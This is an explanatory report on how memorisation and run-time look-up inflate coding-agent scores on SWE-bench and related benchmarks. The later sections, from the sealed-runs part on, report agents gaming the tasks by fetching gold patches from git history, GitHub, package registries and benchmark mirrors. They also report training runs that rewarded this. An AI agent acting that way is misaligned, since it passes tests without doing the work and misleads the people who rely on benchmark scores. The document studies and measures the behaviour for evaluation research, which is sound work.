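- **GPT-5.2** received the ID of a Django task and part of its title, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function, and wrote the condition that the gold patch adds, word for word. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. The function can also look for a username under another name, such as an email field. The gold patch adds its check after that search and GPT-5.2 added it before, so a login that supplied only an email address and a password would fail.
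- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It correctly named the file and function, and quoted a comment and the code below it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before the fix. A model could have memorised them from the old source code without ever seeing the patch.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of the task django-11099. It described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and wrote out the changed lines with their correct line numbers. This is the strongest of the three examples, because the prompt contained nothing about the bug.

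OpenAI did not publish how many tasks produced strong evidence, so the probe does not show how common such memories are.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. Human experts broke each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from the most general to the most specific. After each answer, they checked whether it contained correct details that the model had not yet seen. Every model tested recalled such details on more than 65% of Verified's tasks.

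That figure includes answers that named an affected file or described the idea behind the fix, which a model might know from familiarity with the project or work out from the issue. Each model recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of the tasks (at least 90), which is the safer estimate of how many solutions the models had partly memorised.

OpenAI's probe also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This may mean the models had seen less of Pro. But Pro's patches are also much longer, so a model is less likely to reproduce one in full even after equal exposure.

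### Repeating a task in separate sessions

A model can also use a memorised solution without being able to recite it on request. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) looks for memorisation in the solutions themselves, on the premise that a model will write somewhat different code each time it solves a problem afresh, but will repeat the same code if it is recalling an answer.

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each. Every attempt was a new session, with nothing carried over from the others. Song then gave each task a contamination score:

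score = 0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*)

Here *g* is the average similarity between the model's five patches and the gold patch, *d* measures how much the five patches differ from one another, and *s* is the spread in their similarity to the gold patch. Five copies of the gold patch would score 1. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

Three tasks passed that mark. The Django login task scored 1.0 and the username task 0.956, and in both cases all five patches were identical. A second Astropy task scored 0.641. Its five patches were nearly identical but unlike the gold patch, which fails the benchmark's tests. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. The other six tasks scored between 0.368 and 0.529.

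Song reports that the method perfectly separated the contaminated tasks from the others. But Song used these results to help decide which tasks counted as contaminated, so the separation was to some extent built in.

The two highest-scoring tasks also have very short fixes. One adds two lines, and the other replaces `$` with `\Z` in two text patterns. Many programmers would write the same code. By contrast, Song chose the three control tasks partly because agents on public leaderboards solved them less than half the time. The method may therefore have separated easy tasks from hard ones. A better control would be a set of equally short fixes written after the model's training ended.

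One result helps check OpenAI's probe. Opus 4.5 had quoted the old code from the Astropy task, but Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for the same task and scored only 0.509. Song concludes that the task was contaminated for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6. It is also possible that neither model had memorised the fix, since Opus 4.5 quoted only code that the fix removed.

### When memory affects the score

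A model that can recite a patch might have solved the task anyway. To show that memory raised a score, researchers need either evidence from the trial itself or a way to make the memory less useful.

In a trial on django-14725, the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had added the parameter and noted that the code it was given might predate that change. It decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

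OpenAI traces the model's knowledge of `edit_only` to Django's release notes, the public lists of changes in each version, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark or the patch. Many developers who use a recent version of Django would also know about `edit_only`, but the test still partly measures what a model happened to read.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, including this one, are together worth 6.2 points on Verified. Memory could have added at most that much through those tasks, and some of the passes may have been good guesses. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of the 31. Memory could also have helped on sound tasks, where a remembered detail is harder to notice because the tests do not depend on it.

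Chen and colleagues tried to make memory less useful by disguising the repositories. They reworded the requests and renamed each project's own files, functions and classes. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the new names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the code still ran normally. They also reordered functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. They ran the tests to check that the rewritten code still had the bug and that everything else still worked.

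All four models they tested did worse:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points |

The team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others.

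The new names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models that the team tested this way, while rewording the request lowered them by at most 2 points. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same patch.

The new names may also have made the tasks harder for anyone, since `LedgerSuite` is a less helpful name than `QuerySet` for code that handles database queries. To check this, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks dated after the model's release. It passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

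This supports the view that the drop on Verified came from lost familiarity, but the check is weak. On Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would mean a loss of only four or five passes, which chance variation could hide.

The drop of 6 to 14 points is an indirect measure of how much memorised solutions add to a score. Part of it reflects general familiarity with famous projects, which is a real though limited skill. Models may also still use some memorised solutions after the disguise, because they could recognise a bug from its description. Most passes remained after the disguise, so familiar names and code cannot account for most of these models' scores.

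### How developers screen their own scores

Developers can check every trial for memorisation. Anthropic explains its method in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model under test had memorised the solution. It looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or the same unusual comments, and is supposed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checks for copied comments.

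If either check flags any attempt by any compared model, Anthropic marks the task as possibly memorised. It then recalculates every model's score without the marked tasks. It repeats this with different probability cut-offs, since no single cut-off is clearly correct.

At a cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Removing the tasks shrank each lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

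The result supports that conclusion for most of Mythos Preview's lead, but it also contains some evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic put more of the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some difficult solutions that the older models could not work out. In one trial, the model developed and tested its own solution, then reproduced the gold patch's exact helper functions at the end. The same document states that Pro's solutions have not leaked publicly, but it reports signs of memorisation on Pro as well.

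Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified. If it passed every flagged task only because of memory, its score without that help would still be roughly 79% to 86%.

That calculation covers only memorisation that the screen can detect. The screen compares finished patches, so it could miss a case like django-14725, where a model remembers one parameter and writes the rest of the code itself. It can also flag a fix the model wrote without memorisation when there is only one sensible way to write it, even though the screen is instructed to ignore such similarities.

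Anthropic also screened the results for Claude Opus 4.7. It reported in the launch announcement that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds without the flagged tasks, but did not report how many tasks it removed. Both of Anthropic's comparisons are between its own models, which may have memorized many of the same solutions. That would raise both scores and leave the difference between them almost unchanged, so a stable lead is better evidence that the newer model improved than that either score is accurate.

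## Old tasks against new and private ones

Memory probes can show that a model knows some of the answers, but it is hard to use them to measure how much that knowledge raises its score. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on tasks it may have seen in training with its scores on tasks it cannot have seen, because they appeared after its training data ended or use code that was never public. If memory helps, the model should score lower on the unseen tasks.

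An early example is LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark of short algorithmic problems. Its developers keep adding problems with known release dates, so testers can score each model on those newer than its training data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that such problems do not test work on a whole repository, where an agent must read many files and run the project's code.

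### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

SWE-rebench applies the idea to repository tasks. It comes from Nebius, which rents computing power to AI developers. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved a single issue, changed the tests and touched no more than 15 files. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote instructions for installing the project. The final check was the same as for SWE-bench.

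This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The team published them so developers could train agents on them, which is one reason the benchmark needs a steady supply of new tasks. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard flags a model's result if it includes any issue older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, because training data usually end some months before a release. Every model runs five times in the same minimal scaffold with the same prompt, so differences in scaffolding cannot explain a drop between benchmarks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on both Verified and the tasks from March and April 2025:

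| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | −18.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | −13.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | −2.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | −3.5 points |
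| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | −1.7 points |

All seven did worse on the newer tasks, but contamination is only one possible reason. According to SWE-rebench's project description, scores may look lower than on Verified because some SWE-rebench tasks may be unclear or unsolvable. The team trained a model to spot unfair tests, using the human ratings behind Verified, but on examples held back from training it agreed with the human rating 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

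By June 2026 the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* had grown to 860 Python tasks in monthly sets (Andriushchenko, 2026). AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on Verified but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench. AI Productivity takes the wider spread as a sign of contamination on Verified. It could also mean that Verified was close to saturation, since harder tasks tend to separate strong models even without contamination.

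SWE-bench-Live comes from Microsoft, which sells the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025, and the team planned to add more every month. An AI agent sets up each project and runs its tests. To keep old code working, the team made the package installer ignore any package version newer than the code.

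The best agent in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the open-source scaffold OpenHands, resolved 19.25% of the tasks. The best published scores on Verified were above 60% at the time, but many of those entries used extra attempts or longer runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same agent on Verified with the same settings. It scored 43.2%, which reduced the gap from more than 40 points to 24.

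### Why scores fall on newer tasks

The remaining 24 points still reflect both contamination and differences between the tasks. The gold patches in SWE-bench-Live change 103 lines on average, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. The agent solved 48% of the tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in a single file, but fewer than 10% of those where the patch touched at least three files or more than 100 lines. Almost a third of the tasks in Verified (161) need only one or two changed lines, according to Deng and colleagues.

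Faulty tasks probably widen the gap too. Wang and colleagues' audit program found major flaws in 35% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks it examined, but in only 4% of those from Verified. If those rates held for every task and the agent failed all the flawed ones, it would score about 30% on the sound tasks in SWE-bench-Live and 45% on those in Verified, shrinking the gap to about 15 points.

Familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories seems to explain little of the gap between Verified and the new tasks. The agent scored 22.96% on the 216 new tasks from eight of those repositories and 18.89% on the 1,103 from other projects. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories, especially as the other projects are smaller. But with only 216 tasks, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The agent's score on those tasks was also still 20 points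 below its score on Verified. The 216 tasks differ from Verified in content too, since none comes from Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified.

### Private code

A task from a company's private code is unlikely to be in any training data, however old it is. The private split of SWE-bench Pro has 276 such tasks from 18 start-ups. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, bought the start-ups' code for it. The company also sells training data and testing services to AI developers.

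The paper's main results do not compare the public and private tasks fairly, because the runs had different limits. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, a difference of 34 points. According to Deng and colleagues' leaderboard, the main public runs allowed 250 turns and had no spending limit. With limits of 50 turns and $2, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public tasks. The private runs appear to have had similar limits, so most of the 34-point difference came from the extra turns and spending allowed in the main public runs.

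The table shows pairs of scores that seem to come from similar set-ups. The 2026 scores come from Morph, a company that sells access to AI models, which copied them in September from Deng and colleagues' public and private leaderboards.

| Model | Year | Public tasks | Private tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 points |
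| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 points |

Every model scored lower on private code, but most of the ability remained. The best private score, 51.5%, went to a model from Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no private scores in September.

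The start-ups' code may be harder, or it may be less like the code that models learn from. The 858 tasks that Scale kept private to check for overfitting would allow a better comparison, because they resemble the public set and come from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale does not plan to publish those results on its leaderboards, according to Deng and colleagues' page for the benchmark.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a smaller benchmark from Specific Labs, a company that licenses private code from other businesses. The benchmark's ten tasks are based on work that those businesses' engineers do. In one, a billing service has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some of its customers set their own rate, some need a price from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. The agent has to apply the right rule to each and report the finished sales to the tax service.

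Eight agents attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI at 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last, at 16.2%.

Ten tasks are too few to establish that order. Running each task eight times shows how reliable an agent is on that task, but little about how it would do on others. If an agent either always passed or always failed each task, its 80 runs would be no more informative than ten, and the margin of error on a score of 38.8% would be about 30 points either way.

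### Newly written tasks

ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers. Most of its tasks use public repositories, but the requested changes are new. Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues barred task authors from using any bug that someone had already fixed in public, and 82 of the 100 tasks start from code dated August or September 2026. The task authors wrote their own solutions and kept them private. During a run, the agent has no internet access and cannot read later changes in the repository's history.

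To check for overlap, the team compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. They matched repositories and task identifiers, measured how similar the requests and code were in meaning, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, although a few tasks concern the same part of a program as a public task. The check cannot rule out familiarity with the repositories, whose code is probably in the models' training data.

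Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead with 67.3% and 63.7%. Of the five other models the team tested, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 between 32% and 34%. These scores include partial credit. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs earned full credit, which is the closer equivalent of a pass on SWE-bench.

By contrast, Opus 5.5's developer reports a score of 89.9% on the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (Deng and colleagues). Contamination should not be assumed to explain the whole difference, because the ExpertCrowd-SWE team selected for difficulty. Its median reference solution changes 471 lines, while the average for SWE-Bench Pro is 107.

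The choice of tasks can greatly affect scores. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark of newly written tasks. DeepSeek's model scored about 39 points higher there than on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Both benchmarks use original tasks, so differences in difficulty and grading probably explain most of that gap. Rankings can also change between benchmarks. Fable 5.1 finished ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE but 17 points behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

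The companies behind these benchmarks also have a stake in the argument, since each favours the kind of task it can supply. Specific Labs says that tasks written by experts are not the work that engineers in real companies do, while Toptal's benchmark relies on such tasks.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

A second model can help separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose a tester has an old set of tasks and a new one. The earlier model finished training before either set appeared, and the later model finished after the old set appeared but before the new one. These scores are invented:

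| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, exposed to neither set | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Later model, possibly exposed to the old set | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

The earlier model could not have memorised either set, so its 10-point drop shows how much harder the new tasks are. The later model drops by 22 points. If greater difficulty accounts for 10 of them, the other 12 are an estimate of what exposure added to its score on the old tasks. Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*:

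effect of exposure = (later model's drop) − (earlier model's drop) = 22 − 10 = 12 points

The estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They might instead lower both scores by the same proportion. The earlier model kept three quarters of its score on the new tasks, so by this reasoning the later model, which scored 48% on them, would have scored 64% on the old tasks without exposure. It scored 70%, which puts the effect of exposure at 6 points instead of 12. The two models should be as close in ability as possible, because the choice of assumption then matters less.

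The test also needs many tasks. If the four scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 12 points would be about 14 points either way with 500 old tasks and 100 new ones, and about 8 with 500 of each. Comparing both models task by task on the same tasks would usually narrow the margin further.

A suitable earlier model is hard to find for SWE-bench. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved only about 2% of the tasks, so its score can barely fall. Even models from that time could have been trained on the fixes, because half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier.

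The published results allow only rougher comparisons. In Badertdinov and colleagues' results, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December 2024 version on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. One would expect this pattern if the newer version had been trained on more of Verified. But both versions came out after Verified, and the new set had only about 100 tasks, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

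The difference is larger on the private split of Pro, where GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Opus 4.6 lost 4.8, a gap of 10.9 points. The margin of error is about 10 points, and it would be wider if it allowed for these being the two most different of the four 2026 models. GPT-5.4 may have gained more from exposure to the public tasks, or the start-ups' code may suit Opus 4.6 better. The comparison also misses any benefit that both models received equally.

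### Whether older tasks are easier

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination within Verified. They reasoned that contamination should favour older tasks, whose fixes have been public for longer. For each of the 500 tasks, they compared the year of the pull request with the share of the top ten leaderboard agents that solved it. The correlation was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to +0.012.

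The negative correlation means agents solved older tasks slightly more often, as you would expect from contamination. But the interval includes zero, and even a true correlation of −0.069 would mean that age accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation between tasks. This is good evidence that success does not depend strongly on a task's age.

The measured correlation between task age and success rate is much weaker evidence against contamination, because all the tasks in Verified are older than the models behind the top entries. If memorisation added 15 points to the success rate on every task, whether the fix dated from 2015 or 2022, the overall score would be 15 points too high but the correlation with age would not change. Liu and colleagues' test could detect contamination only if the models had memorised older fixes more thoroughly than newer ones. Even then, differences in difficulty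 could hide the effect, for example if the older bugs were harder to fix.

A more informative test would use tasks from both before and after the end of a model's training data. SWE-bench-Live comes close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but few, if any, from early 2025. Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend in its success rate between early 2024 and early 2025, only a slight dip in the last quarter of 2024 and a recovery in the next quarter.

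Merely having the fix public on GitHub seems to have added little to that model's score. But each quarter had only about 250 tasks, so the test could have missed an effect of five or six points. The result also may not apply to Verified, because people have copied and discussed its tasks and solutions far more than ordinary pull requests, which gives models more chances to memorise them.

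## Sealed runs: what happens when agents cannot look up the fix

An agent can find a public fix while it works, even if it doesn't remember one. To measure this run-time contamination, researchers give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with the usual access to the internet and the repository's history, and once in a sealed run without that access. Because the tasks are identical, a lower score in the sealed run can't be due to harder tasks, as it could be when researchers compare old benchmarks with new ones.

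### Where the answers are

A benchmark's creators set up a task by copying a project's repository and resetting it to the point just before the fix. Git, the program that records the project's history, does not erase later changes during the reset. The fix can stay in the copy, on another branch or in storage that no branch points to, often with a commit message that matches the issue.

More copies of the fix are on the web. GitHub shows the merged pull request and the repaired files, and package registries distribute later releases of the software that include the fix. Repaired code may even be on the machine the agent is using. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes one agent that took a Django fix from the repository's history. On other benchmarks, agents copied working code from a build folder and from a second copy of the project's source.

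Benchmarks are also online. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

### The flaw in the repository history

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites two reports from 2025 that agents on SWE-bench had read later changes containing the gold patch. Jacob Kahn filed one of the reports with the benchmark's maintainers. NIST points out that because the maintainers publish records of the runs behind each leaderboard entry, others could check how far the flaw had affected the results.

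The maintainers then removed the later history from the benchmark's images, the packaged copies of each project that agents work in. They cleaned up the history further in early 2026, according to Jain's post for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. These changes did not fix copies that testers had already downloaded, or other benchmarks with the same flaw.

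Poolside, which trains coding models, ran into the flaw in SWE-bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% over a weekend during a training run, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The team found that the agent had been searching the repository's history for the reference solution.

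The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a pass. Copying the fix earns the same reward as working it out, so the model can learn to look for existing fixes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another training run, where agents took the reference code from repository history, GitHub and downloaded packages.

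After Poolside deleted the later history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, with mixed success. The block also interfered with the software that sets up and grades the tasks, which needed GitHub to install other programs.

### Cursor's experiment

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. For the study Jain published in June 2026, an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on Pro and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor was given the request and the full record of each run, but not whether the run had passed.

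The agent looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

Some agents searched for the fix after noticing a clue that one existed. One task comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but that copy already included the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the gold patch.

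Cursor then repeated the benchmark in sealed runs. It replaced each repository's history with a single starting entry and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked the internet, except for an approved list of package registries. Jain reports these results for Pro and for SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Benchmark and model | Open runs | Sealed runs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
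| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.7 Max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

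Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on Pro.

The 63% figure sounds much worse than the 14-point drop, but the two are compatible. Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of the tasks in open runs, so passes with a retrieved fix cover 0.63 × 87.1%, or about 55% of all tasks. If the agent had been unable to solve any of these by itself, sealing would have cost it 55 points. Suppose instead that all the lost passes were among these tasks and that nothing else changed. The share of them that the agent still passed is then:

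(54.9 − 14.1) / 54.9 ≈ 0.74

On this estimate, the agent passed roughly three quarters of the tasks even when it could not look up the fix. The assumption won't be exactly right, because an agent rarely passes the same tasks in every run. But even if the sealed agent had passed every task it failed in the open runs, it would still have had to pass about half of the retrieved ones to reach 73.0%. Looking up the fix therefore often replaced work the model could have done, so the share of retrieved passes is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

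Sealing has a larger effect on the apparent progress between models. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 Max in open runs and 6.0 points higher in sealed runs. The sealed gain is still about 18 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, but the open scores make the improvement look about two and a half times as large.

The ranking changes too. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists on Multilingual, Composer 2.5 falls from ninth in the open runs to last in the sealed ones, while Opus 4.6 Max rises from 15th to eighth.

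Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models look up answers far more often than older ones. Anthropic's models fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 lost no more points in sealed runs than GPT-5.4. The loss also seems to grow with effort. Opus 4.8 lost between 4 and 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 or 9 at its two highest, perhaps because an agent that works for longer has more time to search.

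### What else could explain the drop

Cursor has a commercial interest in the study's results. It competes with Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and it uses the study to recommend benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the study was probably not designed to flatter Cursor, because Cursor's own model, Composer, lost the most on Pro. Jain writes that the company doesn't consider Composer's open score there reliable.

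Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench maintainers' repair, so agents may have less history to search in current images. This affects only a small part of the result, because the agent used repository history in 9% of runs and the web in 57%. Agents also tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so another tester using a different prompt could find a larger or smaller effect with the same model.

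One also cannot subtract 14 points from someone else's published score. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 on Pro is 69.2%, about 18 points below Cursor's open score and slightly below its sealed score. Anthropic may have blocked some look-ups, or the difference may come from the scaffold and effort setting.

Sealing also takes away legitimate help. A programmer can read a library's documentation online, or check the earlier history to learn why someone wrote a line a certain way. Cursor's agents lost most of the web and all of the earlier history, so they would have passed fewer tasks even if they had never looked for a fix.

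Flawed tests could also make the sealed score too low. An agent that finds the merged change can pass tasks whose tests require details missing from the request. The open score of 87.1% is above every ceiling that OpenAI's reviews imply for Pro (66% to 77%), while the sealed score of 73.0% falls inside that range. Part of the 14-point drop may therefore come from tests rejecting valid solutions once agents could no longer look up the fix.

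Other gaps in the experiment could make the sealed score too high. Cursor left package registries open so that agents could install software, and Poolside had caught agents searching registries for reference code. A model can also use a fix it remembers from training. The auditing model's accuracy is uncertain too, because Jain reports no comparison with human judgements. That uncertainty affects the 63% but not the drop in scores, which comes from the ordinary grader.

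### Later tests

The closest replication is from the chip company NVIDIA. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task, with the same simple scaffold. They removed later history from every run, so the open and sealed runs differ only in internet access. The same three models then acted as judges of all the runs, and their majority vote decided whether each agent had used outside help:

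| Model | Open runs | Sealed runs | Drop | Open runs that passed with such help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 9.4 points | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 12.6 points | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 12.7 points | 72.1% |

These drops are somewhat larger than the 9.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost on the same benchmark. The calculation for Cursor's agent gives similar results here. If every lost pass had relied on outside help, the models still passed 74% to 82% of the runs that had relied on such help when they had no internet. But the last column includes fixes that a model wrote from memory, which sealing cannot prevent. The judges still counted 15% to 26% of the sealed runs as passing with help from memory or other sources.

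On the Qwen model's runs, the judges' decisions matched human decisions 87.8% of the time on whether the agent had tried to get outside help and 82.3% of the time on whether it had succeeded. The percentages in the last column are therefore approximate.

Ludwig and colleagues also tested the models on DeepSWE, whose newly written tasks have no merged fix to find. Without the internet, scores there fell by 4.4, 1.5 and 4.4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much general web access helps. If it helps as much on Multilingual, between 5 and 11 points of each model's drop there came from losing access to known fixes. But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so chance could account for much of its smaller drops. The judges also counted 3% to 8% of the open runs on DeepSWE as passing with outside help.

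A benchmark built from a company's own code can have the same problem if the agent can reach the project's later history. Superconductor, which sells custom benchmarks, built one from ten pull requests in its own codebase. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that agents retrieved the real solution in 49 of 339 runs. They reused it directly in 32 of those runs and studied it while writing their own in the other 17.

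Superconductor then removed all history later than each task's starting point and blocked direct access to GitHub. Unlike Cursor, it kept the earlier history, so agents could still see how the code had developed. When it reran the affected tests, the agent that had ranked first, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's scaffold, fell to eighth. With only ten tasks, chance could explain some of the movement in the ranking, but according to the records of the earlier runs, this agent had been among those that used the real solutions most often.

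Agents still look for the answer when access to it is blocked. In Ludwig and colleagues' runs on Multilingual, agents searched for outside help or used remembered code in 59% to 91% of their attempts, and cutting off the internet hardly changed that. Gui studied the same behaviour on 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had read-only access to files and no access to the internet or later repository history.

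All eight models that Gui compared with Opus 4.8 searched for the answer at some point, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. They usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched when they got stuck. Some of Gui's evidence is ambiguous because it includes listing the machine's installed software, which a programmer might do for other reasons. Gui accepts this explanation for one task that concerned a failed build.

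That task was the only one on which Opus 4.8 did anything suspicious. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but this is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model retrieved the fix in more than half of its runs. Different prompts and working conditions may explain the discrepancy. Gui's agents could only analyse the code, while Cursor's worked at maximum effort with open access to the web. Twenty tasks with no fix to find are too little evidence that a model would ignore a fix it could easily look up.

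Gui also argues that models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them. The experiment did not test this claim, because it did not compare models with different training. Poolside's sudden jump and the behaviour in *Maco-RL* and *Agent Lightning v1.0* make the claim plausible.

### When looking something up is cheating

Adams and colleagues do not think that every search is cheating. In one task about path tracing, a method of drawing images by simulating light, an agent found a related program on its author's website, but it was not a copy of the solution. They argue that connecting a problem to similar solved problems is an important engineering skill. They also want agents to be free to read the source code of software that a project depends on, as programmers do.

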